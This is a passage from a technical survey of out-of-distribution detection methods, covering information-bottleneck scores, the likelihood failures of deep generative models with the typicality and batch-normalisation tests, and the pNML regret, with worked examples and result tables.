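DAB with ten centroids did better than the ensemble, which combines the predictions of separately trained networks and has about five times as many parameters. Both VIBs did worse than the ordinary classifier.

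The most informative comparison is between DAB and the mixture VIB, which both have ten reference distributions, nearly the same number of parameters and an accuracy of 95.9%. Each also minimises a coding cost in training and uses it as the score at inference. Consistency between training and inference therefore can't explain the gap between 0.715 and 0.986, which also doesn't show in their accuracy.

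The likely cause is how well each method fits its reference distributions to the training data. The VIB learned its mixture by ordinary gradient descent. Apostolopoulou and colleagues counted the test images closest to each component and found that the VIB's components mixed features of different classes. The images closest to each DAB centroid came mostly from one class, with some confusion between similar classes such as cats and dogs. These counts are indirect evidence, and DAB also differs from the VIB in fitting whole encodings instead of randomly drawn codes. However, a mixture of ten normal distributions is more flexible than a single one, so the mixture VIB should not have done worse than the single-distribution VIB unless it was fitted poorly.

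Using the same quantity in the training loss and the score is not enough to detect out-of-distribution inputs reliably. The rate measures distance from the reference distribution. If that distribution describes the training data poorly, a large rate is weak evidence that an input is unfamiliar.

Two further tests suggest that consistency still helps. The first compared scores from a single trained DAB network. On SVHN, the expected distance had an AUROC of 0.986, against 0.964 for the entropy and 0.959 for the largest probability. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.922, 0.891 and 0.889. The entropy and largest probability used only one random code per image, which may have made them noisier. In the second test, reducing β from 0.001 to 0.0001 lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.922 to 0.700, so the distance is a good score only if it has enough weight in the loss to shape the encodings.

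Reducing the code from eight dimensions to two also lowered AUROC, to 0.748 on SVHN and 0.678 on CIFAR-100, while increasing it to ten gave about the same results as eight. This is consistent with Fischer's finding that retaining too little information is worse than retaining too much.

For ImageNet, Apostolopoulou and colleagues added DAB to a ResNet-50 with existing weights, using 1,000 centroids and 80-dimensional codes. The outliers were the 2,000 photographs of ImageNet-O:

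| Method | AUROC on ImageNet-O | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five, entropy | 0.642 | 78.4% |
| DAB, whole network fine-tuned | 0.743 | 76.1% |
| DAB, ResNet-50 weights fixed | 0.732 | 74.7% |

Fixing the ResNet-50 weights lowered AUROC by only about one point, although most of the network was then not trained to minimise the score. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit by training a small addition to a finished model. The margin over the ensemble may overstate DAB's advantage on other outliers, because ImageNet-O contains photographs selected because a ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to the wrong classes. This puts any confidence score from similar networks at a disadvantage.

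DAB's distance detected classification errors better than the rate had on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it identified misclassified images with an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.951 for the ensemble. On ImageNet it slightly outperformed the ensemble, with 0.868 against 0.861, but only after Apostolopoulou and colleagues changed the loss to push misclassified training images away from the codebook. They removed this change for the ImageNet-O test, so the ImageNet misclassification and ImageNet-O results come from differently trained models.

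The distance also works for models that don't output class probabilities. In a regression task, predicting the energy efficiency of buildings, DAB detected inputs from four unrelated datasets with AUROCs between 0.978 and 0.989, compared with 0.967 to 0.977 for an ensemble of four networks.

### Bottlenecks in work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent research trains with a bottleneck but does not use the rate as a score. For example, *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on graph data, trains three representations with VIB losses and then detects outliers from the logits or the energy. In *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences*, Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025) compared six bottleneck losses on MNIST, with Gaussian noise as the outliers. The VIB had an AUROC of 0.946, which is weak for a task as easy as separating digits from noise, and their own loss reached 1.000.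 They followed the protocol of *Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2020), which uses ODIN as the detector, so the comparison tests the training losses and not the rate.

*InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) applies the fully consistent version to robotics. It retrained the networks that steer a robot from camera images, with the robot's action in place of the class label. The training loss penalizes each image's rate relative to a standard normal distribution, and the robot computes the same rate as it drives. When the rate is too high, the robot identifies the part of the image responsible and backs up or turns away. With this system, a robot completed a 300-metre route through indoor and outdoor areas without human help.

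Wang and colleagues set the threshold using held-out recordings of normal driving, cut into segments of equal length. They compute the average rate at each time step and add a margin, chosen so that the desired share of normal segments never exceeds the threshold. This controls false alarms over a whole segment, which matters more for a moving robot than the error rate on single images.

They argue that penalising the rate in training makes foreign images likely to produce codes far from the reference distribution. The loss does not guarantee this, as the free encoding in the one-dimensional example shows. Their examples are encouraging but mixed. The system correctly identified a person's leg and a door as obstacles, but reacted too early to chairs and tables.

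Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion*, use two scores in a model that predicts whether a pedestrian intends to cross the road. One is the rate relative to a standard normal distribution, which is also part of the loss. The other, fitted after training, is the Mahalanobis distance between the mean of an input's code and the average for the training data. They say the rate measures deviation from the prior, while the Mahalanobis distance measures deviation from the training distribution. Withholding predictions on the 20% of cases ranked most anomalous by Mahalanobis distance raised accuracy by up to 0.4 percentage points.

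The pedestrian model also lacks a safeguard that a VIB normally has. In a VIB, the decoder receives only the code, so the encoder must give different classes different codes even though this raises the rate. In the pedestrian model, the classifier uses features from before the bottleneck, so its accuracy doesn't depend on the codes. The rate penalty then pushes the encoder towards giving every pedestrian the same encoding, the standard normal distribution, for which the rate is zero.

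## Likelihood scores in training mode and evaluation mode

A generative model learns the distribution p(x) of whole images. The code length it assigns to an image, −log₂ p(x), covers every pixel, unlike the rate. Researchers usually divide this length by the number of pixel values to get bits per dimension. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Each value takes 8 bits uncompressed and about 3.5 bits with a good model.

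Training minimises the average code length of the training images, so scoring a new image by its code length seems fully consistent with training.

### Outliers with shorter codes

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this score with Glow, a normalizing flow. A normalizing flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a code of the same size. Its likelihood is

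log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where p_z is usually a standard normal distribution. The second term, called the volume term, accounts for how much f stretches the space around x.

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 needed 3.464 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 test photographs and only 2.389 for SVHN house numbers. It therefore assigned higher likelihood to the out-of-distribution images, with codes about 3,300 bits shorter per image. Similarly, a model trained on Fashion-MNIST needed 2.958 bits per dimension for garments and 1.833 for MNIST digits. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give photographs shorter codes. Two other types of generative model, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and PixelCNN, also assigned higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout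 training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

A flow with the same volume term for every image also failed, although the volume term had seemed to be the cause. Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximate explanation for that flow from pixel statistics. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less around them. Under the approximation, these statistics give the house numbers a higher expected likelihood, whatever the flow's parameters.

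The same thing happens in one dimension. Samples from a standard normal distribution have an average code length of 1.42 nats under that distribution. Values with the same mean and a quarter of the variance average only 1.04 nats under it, because they lie closer to the peak. As expected, Nalisnick and colleagues found that turning an image grey shortened its code, and that images of a single colour had the shortest codes of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

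### Density as discrimination against noise

The equivalence that Bitterwolf and colleagues proved between density scores and discrimination against uniform noise suggests another explanation. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the noise has a density of 1 everywhere. With λ noise images for every ID image, the discriminator's optimal output is

p(in|x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + λ)

This always increases with p_in(x), so the two scores rank images in the same order. For example, with λ = 1, densities of 3 and 9 give outputs of 0.75 and 0.90.

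A smooth picture of a house number looks even less like noise than a textured photograph does, so a learned density unsurprisingly assigns it a higher likelihood.

However, the equivalence holds only for a perfect density and a perfect discriminator. If house numbers never occur in the CIFAR-10 distribution, their true density is zero and both scores would reject them. In practice, neither the photographs nor the noise include anything like a house number, so the training data do not determine how the discriminator scores one. In experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues, discriminators and generative models performed similarly, and both did poorly compared with methods that use class labels.

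### Typical sets

A third explanation is that a high-density image need not be a typical one. Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is flipped 100 times. The most likely single sequence is all heads. Its surprisal is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats per flip, while the coin's entropy is 0.325 nats per flip.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, 100 heads in a row is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and their combined probability is 13%, compared with 0.003% for all heads. Sequences with 5 to 15 tails account for 94% of the probability, and their surprisal is between 0.215 and 0.435 nats per flip. Someone who sees 100 heads in a row therefore has good reason to suspect a different coin, even though that is the most likely single sequence.

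The typical set contains the sequences whose average surprisal is within a small distance ε of the entropy H:

| −(1/N) Σ ln p(x_n) − H | ≤ ε

For long sequences, almost all the probability lies in this set. A similar effect occurs in a normal distribution with many dimensions. Its density is highest at the mean, but nearly all samples lie about √d standard deviations from it, where d is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-sized image, that is about 55 standard deviations. If the mean is a plain grey image, the model gives that image the highest density but almost never generates it.

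### The typicality test

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test for a batch of M inputs. The score is the distance between the batch's average code length and the model's entropy, so a batch counts as anomalous if its average code length is either too short or too long.

The test has three steps:

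1. Estimate the entropy by the average code length of the training images. This worked markedly better than averaging over images generated by the model.
2. Draw many random batches of size M from held-out ID images, compute the score for each batch, and set the threshold at the 99th percentile.
3. Flag a new batch if its score exceeds the threshold.

Out-of-distribution images are easier to detect in batches because the code lengths of single images vary widely. Suppose garments average 3.0 bits per dimension with a standard deviation of 0.6, and digits average 2.0. A typical digit is then 1.7 standard deviations from the garment average, so a threshold that flags it would also flag many garments. The average of ten garments has a standard deviation of 0.19, so the average of ten digits is more than five standard deviations away.

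The table gives the share of outlier batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST contains letters in various typefaces.

| Model and training data | Outliers | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
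| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test wrongly flagged between 1% and 5% of ID batches in these experiments. It failed with PixelCNN on NotMNIST because the letters and garments had almost the same distribution of likelihoods. No batch size helps in that case, at least for a test that uses only likelihoods. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces had the same problem with CIFAR photographs. With the CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

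The formula also works with M = 1, and *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied it this way. A single image can then be tested on its own, but the test loses the benefit of averaging.

### Batch normalisation and its two modes

The typicality test changes how a detector uses the model's likelihood, but not how that likelihood is computed. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, Song, Song and Ermon (2019) questioned whether the likelihood computed at inference is the one that training optimised.

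Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature z:

BN(z) = γ (z − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

Here γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The mean and variance come from the current batch in training mode and from stored averages over the training data in evaluation mode. Developers normally switch to evaluation mode at inference so that an input's score doesn't depend on the other inputs in its batch.

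The two modes compute different objectives. In training mode, the "likelihood" of one image depends on the rest of its batch. Song and colleagues prove that this is still a valid probability density for that image when the other images are fixed. For large batches, the total over a batch approximates the log-likelihood of a joint distribution in which the images are not independent. In evaluation mode, the images are independent, so the usual likelihood score is not quite the quantity that training optimised.

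Song and colleagues measured how much this matters with RealNVP, another normalizing flow. The table gives average bits per dimension.

| Training data | Test images | Evaluation mode | Training mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.92 | 2.94 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.74 | 9.47 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.48 | 3.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.44 | 11.10 |

Switching to training mode hardly changed the code lengths of in-distribution images but made those of the outliers several times as long. House-number images took 11.10 bits per dimension, more than the 8 bits needed to store them uncompressed. Training mode therefore corrects the order of the two datasets without changing the trained weights or training on outliers.

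Only the formula is fully consistent between training and this experiment, so the result is weaker evidence for consistency than it seems. During training, every image shares its batch with other ID images, but here each house-number image shared its batch with other house-number images. This gave the detector information about p_out that no single image contains.

### A two-variable example

Song and colleagues illustrate the effect with a flow that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one batch-normalisation step:

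z₁ = x₁

z₂ = x₂ + γ (x₁ − mean) / √variance + β

The mean and variance are those of x₁. In the training data, x₁ is almost exactly −1 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ is 0. The mean of x₁ is therefore 0 and its variance is 1. The reference distribution for z₁ and z₂ is standard normal, and the volume term is zero. With γ = 1 and β = 0, the expected log-likelihood in nats is

−ln 2π − ½ (average z₁² + average z₂²)

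For training data, both averages are 1, so the result is −1.84 − 1 = −2.84 in either mode.

Now suppose x₁ is spread uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 in the OOD data, which gives it a variance of 1/12. In evaluation mode, the stored variance is 1, so z₂ equals x₁ and both averages are 1/12. The expected log-likelihood is −1.84 − 0.08 = −1.92, which is higher than for the training data. In training mode, the layer divides by the batch's own standard deviation, which gives z₂ a variance of 1. The expected log-likelihood is then −1.84 − ½(0.08 + 1) = −2.38.

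Training mode lowers the likelihood of the outliers but does not correct the order, because their score of −2.38 is still higher than the training data's −2.84. The change between modes separates the two groups, since it is 0.46 nats for the outliers and zero for the training data.

The example shows a possible mechanism, but maximum-likelihood training would not produce this flow. Song and colleagues derive γ = 1 from a formula that includes a ln γ term, but that term is absent when the volume term is zero. Without it, the likelihood is highest at γ = 0, where batch normalisation has no effect.

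### The permutation test

Song and colleagues base their detector on the change between modes. They mix test images with training images in a batch of fixed size, where r is the share of test images. When r is close to 0, the batch statistics resemble the stored averages used in evaluation mode. When r is close to 1, the test images determine the statistics, as in training mode.

The detector computes a test image's average log-likelihood over random batches with r = 0.1 and again with r = 0.9, then takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The image's score is the rank of this difference among the differences for the training images. The absolute value is useful because the likelihood can rise or fall. In the two-variable example, if x₁ had a variance of 4, switching to training mode would raise the log-likelihood from −5.84 to −4.34.

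The table compares AUROCs. The two-sided rank measures how far an image's likelihood is from the middle of the training images' likelihoods, much like a typicality test with M = 1. WAIC combines the average likelihood with a penalty for disagreement among separately trained models. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

| Model and training data | Outliers | Likelihood | Two-sided rank | WAIC | Permutation test |
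|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP, Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP, Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.89 |

The results on MNIST and SVHN are partly due to the use of batches, since the typicality test also detected every batch of ten on these pairs. The results on KMNIST and ImageNet are more impressive, because the likelihoods of these images in evaluation mode are so similar to those of ID images that the two-sided rank does no better than chance. The permutation test must therefore be using information that those likelihoods do not contain.

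Song and colleagues also generated artificial house numbers and adjusted their variability until their likelihoods fell in the middle of the CIFAR-10 range, so the two-sided rank could not detect them. Switching to training mode still made generated house numbers detectable. With the generator's default setting, their average code length rose from 2.88 to 328 bits per dimension.

### Single inputs and mixed batches

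The permutation test has trouble detecting a digit that arrives alone. In a batch with 63 training garments, the digit barely affects the batch's mean and variance, so its score is close to its evaluation-mode score, and in that mode digits look more ordinary than garments. Detectors that fit a divergence estimate to the whole test set also need many test inputs.

Song and colleagues varied the share of outliers in each batch to see how many the test needs, and compared the results with evaluation mode. The table gives AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. With 64 images per batch, a 15% share is about ten outliers.

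| Model | Outliers | 15% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealNVP | SVHN | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RealNVP | ImageNet | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| PixelCNN++ | SVHN | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PixelCNN++ | ImageNet | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

They conclude that the test can detect outliers reliably even when outliers are a small part of the test data. The experiment does not show this, because they scored each dataset separately. The outliers shared batches with other outliers and known training images, and the ID test images never shared a batch with outliers. In deployment, a detector would have to separate garments from digits that arrive together.

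The two-variable example suggests that this could fail badly. In an evenly mixed batch, the variance of x₁ is 0.54. The log-likelihood of the outliers is only 0.04 nats lower than in evaluation mode, while that of the ID inputs is 0.42 nats lower. The permutation test would then rank the ID inputs as more anomalous than the outliers. Real networks have many layers and may behave differently, but the example shows that the test can detect a shift in a batch without identifying which inputs caused it.

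### Typicality or estimation error

Researchers still disagree about why likelihood fails to detect outliers. According to the typical-set explanation, even an accurate model can give outliers high density. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) defend this view in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They generalise the typicality test and argue that its success shows a likelihood test can fail without the model being badly calibrated.

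Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to estimation error instead. If house numbers had high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, someone who kept collecting CIFAR-10 images would eventually collect a house number. They consider this implausible, although they admit nobody can test it. If house numbers can never occur, their true density is zero, and a model that assigns them high density has estimated it wrongly.

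This explanation must account for why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never seems to generate house numbers. Zhang and colleagues use a counting example. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images and 100 possible outliers, and a model shifts 0.01% of the probability from the ID images to the outliers. Each outlier then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each ID image, yet the model generates an outlier only once in 10,000 samples. The error adds just 0.0001 nats to the average code length of the ID images. A model can therefore have excellent likelihoods on test data and generate convincing images while assigning every outlier a higher likelihood than any ID image.

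Song and colleagues also blame a poor fit. For example, if the data form two narrow peaks at −1 and 1, the best-fitting single normal distribution has its highest density at 0, where there are no data.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. In the coin example, replacing one sequence with 90 heads by the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, so small size and high probability do not justify excluding all heads. They reinterpret the typicality test as a correction for a known model error. If models tend to assign too much density to outliers, flagging unusually high densities will help, whether or not typicality is the right definition of an ID input.

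Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect model's densities would not be enough to identify out-of-distribution inputs, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe them. Typicality has the same weakness. Suppose each picture is described by its brightness, and a developer replaces the brightness with its percentile among the training images. This loses no information, but every picture now has a density of 1 and a surprisal of 0. The entropy is also 0, so every picture passes the typicality test. Le Lan and Dinh show that such a transformation exists in any number of dimensions under weak assumptions.

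Their argument assumes that the true density is positive everywhere. Zhang and colleagues reply that an impossible input remains impossible in any coordinates. The disagreement is therefore about whether the outliers of interest could ever occur in the training distribution. If the training distribution consists of garments, a digit probably could not occur in it, but a strange garment may well.

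Li and colleagues raise a related objection using the many-dimensional normal distribution. Its centre looks atypical when judged by distance from the mean, because nearly all samples are far away, but typical when judged by the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all samples. The choice of which property to measure has to be made by someone, and it depends on the outliers.

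### Work from 2025 and 2026

Better density models have not solved the problem. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP models of different sizes on celebrity faces and used CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. As the models assigned higher likelihood to the faces, AUROC rose at first but eventually fell. They also scored images by the training loss of a diffusion model, a newer type of image generator, trained on ImageNet. It detected wildlife photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct textures accurately from noisy versions, even though it had not trained on them.

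*OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) found that partly trained flows mostly outperformed fully trained ones, especially on outliers with very different content. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar result in a controlled experiment, in which they treated one Glow model as the true distribution and trained a second on its samples. The second model was less accurate, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45, but it detected celebrity faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density. Minimising the code length of ID images is a different objective from separating them from outliers, so improving the first can worsen the second.

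Changing what the model encodes appears more promising. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem comes from the properties of pixel data rather than from likelihood itself. They used a diffusion model to estimate the likelihood of features from pretrained networks, and report results on par with the best existing detectors. The kind of data also matters. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why the failure is rare in tabular data.

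Other recent methods keep the generative model but take more than one number from it. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses a flow to map each input back to noise and tests whether the result fits the expected noise distribution. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises likelihood ratios, typicality tests and similar remedies for relying on one or a few summary numbers. It uses a probabilistic circuit, which is a density model built from many small components, and keeps each component's likelihood response. Like the original typicality test, it judges whole batches.

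## The regret of predictive normalized maximum likelihood

A density model or classifier normally stays fixed after training. Predictive normalized maximum likelihood (pNML) instead simulates training at inference. It measures how well the model could have fitted a new input under each possible label, and gives the input a higher score when several labels could have been fitted well.

For an input x and K classes, the procedure repeats three steps for every class y:

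1. Add x to the training set with the label y.
2. Refit the model on the enlarged set.
3. Record a_y, the probability that the refitted model gives to y for the input x.

The K recorded probabilities come from different models, so they usually add up to more than 1. Dividing each by their sum gives a valid prediction, and the logarithm of the sum is the regret:

q(y|x) = a_y / Σ_j a_j

Γ(x) = ln Σ_j a_j

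Suppose there are only two classes, shirts and coats. For an ordinary shirt, refitting with the label "shirt" might give "shirt" a probability of 0.95, while refitting with "coat" gives "coat" only 0.15, because the many similar shirts in the training set limit how much the model's prediction can change. The sum is 1.10 and the regret is 0.10 nats. For a digit unlike anything in the training set, the model might fit either label, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.80. The sum is 1.75 and the regret is 0.56 nats.

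Refitting can't lower the probability of the added label. The original model had the lowest possible loss on the training set, so any model with a lower loss on the enlarged set must give the added label a higher probability. The refitted probabilities of the K labels therefore sum to between 1 and K, and the regret, which is the logarithm of that sum, lies between 0 and ln K, or 2.30 nats for ten classes.

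### The minimax property

The regret is also an excess code length. Imagine a "genie" that knows the true label y of the test input and refits the model with it, but may only use models of the same type. Its code for the label has length −ln a_y. A learner that has to predict without knowing the label, and announces the distribution q, needs −ln q(y). The excess is

−ln q(y) + ln a_y = ln [a_y / q(y)]

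Fogel and Feder proved in 2018 that the pNML prediction minimises the largest excess over all labels. The pNML prediction, q(y) = a_y / Σ_j a_j, has the same excess, Γ, for every label. Any other distribution also sums to 1, so it must give some label a smaller probability than pNML does, and its excess is larger than Γ if that label is the true one.

Regret is a worst case for one input, whereas KL divergence averages over a distribution. The proof assumes nothing about how test inputs or labels arise, so an adversary could even choose the labels. Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021), in *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard this as a theoretical justification for using regret as a detector, because nobody knows the distribution of OOD inputs in advance.

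The guarantee only weakly justifies using the regret to detect OOD inputs. It concerns predicting a label, and a digit has no correct label for a classifier of garments, so there is no genie to measure the regret against. The guarantee also doesn't imply that OOD inputs have a higher regret than ID inputs. *GradPCA* proves that every detector fails on some OOD distribution, and this includes the regret. The regret ranks inputs correctly only if outliers tend to be inputs for which the model could easily have learned any label.

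The full procedure also takes a lot of compute, since ten classes require ten refits for every test image. An earlier version for deep networks fine-tuned the last layers for each combination of image and label. Zhou and Levine later reduced the computation with an approximate Bayesian method.

### A closed form for the last layer

Bibas and colleagues avoid refitting altogether by treating the trained network as a fixed feature extractor and updating only its last layer, for which they derive a formula. Let x now stand for the input's features just before that layer, and let X be a matrix with the features of one training image in each row. The formula needs a number t that measures how poorly the training set covers the direction of x:

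u = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

t = u / (1 + u)

If x has a nonzero component orthogonal to every training image, t is 1. Statisticians call t the leverage of x, the influence that a new data point has on its own fitted value.

Suppose 1,000 garments have two-dimensional features of length 1, and their squared components sum to 999 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A new input along the first direction has u = 1/999, so t is about 0.001 and the garments almost completely determine the model's output there. An input along the second direction has u = 1 and t = 0.5. If the second sum were 0.01 instead of 1, t would be 0.99.

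More training data reduces t. With ten times as many garments of the same kind, t in the second direction falls from 0.5 to 0.09. Paplhám and colleagues' objection to classifier uncertainty applies here too, because extra garments can lower a digit's regret. This should only do limited damage to the ranking, since t also falls for ID inputs and remains 1 in directions that neither the old nor the new garments use.

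The closed form follows from a standard update rule for least-squares fitting. Adding x with a target value moves the layer's output for x a fraction t of the way towards that target. Let f_i be the logit of class i, p_i its probability and S the sum of exp(f_j) over all classes. Bibas and colleagues set the target for the added label to ln S, so the update proceeds as follows:

1. The logit of class i changes from f_i to f_i + t(ln S − f_i), which equals f_i − t ln p_i.
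2. Its exponential changes from S p_i to S p_i^(1−t), while those of the other classes still add up to S(1 − p_i).
3. Dividing by the new total gives the refitted probability.

The result is

a_i = p_i / [p_i + p_i^t (1 − p_i)]

and the regret is again ln Σ a_i. The table shows the calculation for a picture to which the network gives probabilities of 0.9 for "shirt" and 0.1 for "coat".

| t | Refit with "shirt" | Refit with "coat" | Sum | Regret (nats) |
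|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 0.260 | 1.165 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.526 | 1.435 | 0.36 |

Nearly all of the regret comes from the unlikely label. At t = 0, the new example doesn't change either probability. At t = 1, one example labelled "coat" raises that label's probability from 0.1 to more than 0.5.

For small t, the formula is approximately a product:

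Γ ≈ t × Σ p_i (1 − p_i)(−ln p_i)

The first factor depends on how well the training set covers the input, and the second on how undecided the classifier is. A confidence score is meant to measure the second factor, so pNML combines a confidence score with a distance score. The product is small if either factor is small.

### Confident predictions

Bibas and colleagues remark that if the network gives one label a probability of 1, the regret is 0 whatever the direction of the input. The closed form does not support this when t = 1. In that case a_i simplifies to 1/(2 − p_i), which is 1 for the certain label and approaches 1/2 for a label whose probability approaches 0. With two classes the sum approaches 1.5 and the regret 0.41 nats. With ten classes it approaches ln 5.5 = 1.70 nats. (The paper prints the simplified expression as 1/(2 − p_i²), which would change the regret in the shirt example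 from 0.36 to 0.29.)

At t = 1, more confident predictions have higher regret. With two classes, the regret is 0.29 nats for an even split, 0.36 for a 0.9/0.1 prediction, and 0.41 for a nearly certain one.

For any fixed t below 1, the remark is correct in the limit, but the regret can fall very slowly as confidence grows:

| Largest probability (two classes) | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 | t = 0.99 | t = 1 |
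|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 0.320 | 0.357 | 0.361 |
| 0.999 | 0.029 | 0.287 | 0.393 | 0.405 |
| 0.999999 | 0.001 | 0.183 | 0.382 | 0.405 |

When an input lies in a direction with almost no training data, the regret is substantial even if the model assigns only a one-in-a-million probability to being wrong. If the training data cover that direction moderately well, a confident prediction has almost no regret.

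At t = 1, an exact refit would give a larger regret than the closed form. If x has a component in a direction absent from every training image, the model's weights can change in that direction without affecting its predictions on the training set. Refitting can therefore bring the probability of whichever label is assigned to x arbitrarily close to 1, and the regret would approach its maximum, ln K, however confident the original prediction was. The closed form does not reach this maximum because its target, ln S, uses the sum from before the update.

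The more practical danger is that an OOD input with a moderate t can have low regret if the network classifies it confidently. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a handwritten 1 has t = 0.5 and the network classifies it as trousers with a probability of 0.999. Its regret is 0.029 nats. A garment with t = 0.1 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has a regret of 0.034 nats. The detector therefore ranks the garment as more anomalous, although the training set covers it much better.

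Bibas and colleagues' own demonstration shows the same behaviour. They fitted a single layer to two classes and two measurements from Iris, a classic flower dataset. The four corners of their plot contain no training flowers, yet the regret is low in two of them, which are far from the decision boundary, and high in the other two.

The regret does better in a second version of the demonstration, which uses flowers from two overlapping classes, so that the largest probability stays below about 0.7 everywhere. The regret is low around the training flowers, including where the classes mix, and rises towards the empty edges. Entropy would be high both in the mixed area and at the edges. The regret can therefore distinguish an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one, provided the classifier is not too confident about the unfamiliar one.

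### Feature length and the published code

For fixed class probabilities, a longer feature vector has a larger t and a higher regret. This is a problem because Bibas and colleagues found that OOD inputs tend to have shorter feature vectors than ID inputs. They therefore rescale the feature vectors of all training and test images to length 1.

The rescaling also makes the class probabilities in the regret differ from the network's normal output, because the researchers' code, *pnml ood detection*, passes the rescaled features to the last layer. If that layer has no constant terms, the rescaling is equivalent to giving each input its own softmax temperature, equal to the original length of its feature vector.

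The foreign input from earlier has features that point in the same direction as a garment's but are ten times as long. If the garment's features have length 1, rescaling reduces the foreign input's logits from (20, 10, 0) to (2, 1, 0), and its largest probability from 0.99995 to 0.665. The two inputs then have the same regret, so the detector can't separate them, whereas every confidence score ranked the foreign input as more ordinary than the garment.

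Predictions for long feature vectors therefore become much less confident, which makes it less likely that an outlier gets a confident prediction and a low regret. If the probabilities are nearly equal for all inputs, the regret depends almost entirely on t, and pNML behaves more like a distance score than a confidence score.

The available implementations differ in how they handle directions without training data. The paper's code inverts XᵀX directly, which works only if the training features span every direction. A separate implementation in the pytorch-ood library, *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.pnml*, uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores the missing directions. An input that lies entirely in those directions therefore gets t = 0 and a regret of zero, the lowest possible score, whereas the paper's formula sets t to 1. Both implementations divide the regret by ln K, which does not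 affect the ranking.

### A squared-error refit of a cross-entropy network

The regret is a post-hoc score that works with any classifier whose last layer feeds a softmax. It requires one pass over the training images to compute XᵀX, but no outliers or tunable settings. It scores each test image separately, so a digit gets the same score alone as in a batch, unlike with the permutation test under batch normalisation.

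The second question, whether the computation is the same in both phases, has a mixed answer. The general pNML procedure is arguably the most faithful imitation of training among the scores considered so far, because it repeats training itself, with the same loss and one more example. The closed form gives up most of this fidelity in exchange for speed:

- Training adjusted every layer, while the update adjusts only the last one.
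- Training minimised cross-entropy, while the update is a squared-error fit. Its formula also assumes that the existing weights already minimise squared error on the training set, which cross-entropy training does not ensure.
- The last layer learned from features of varying lengths, while the detector gives it features of length 1.

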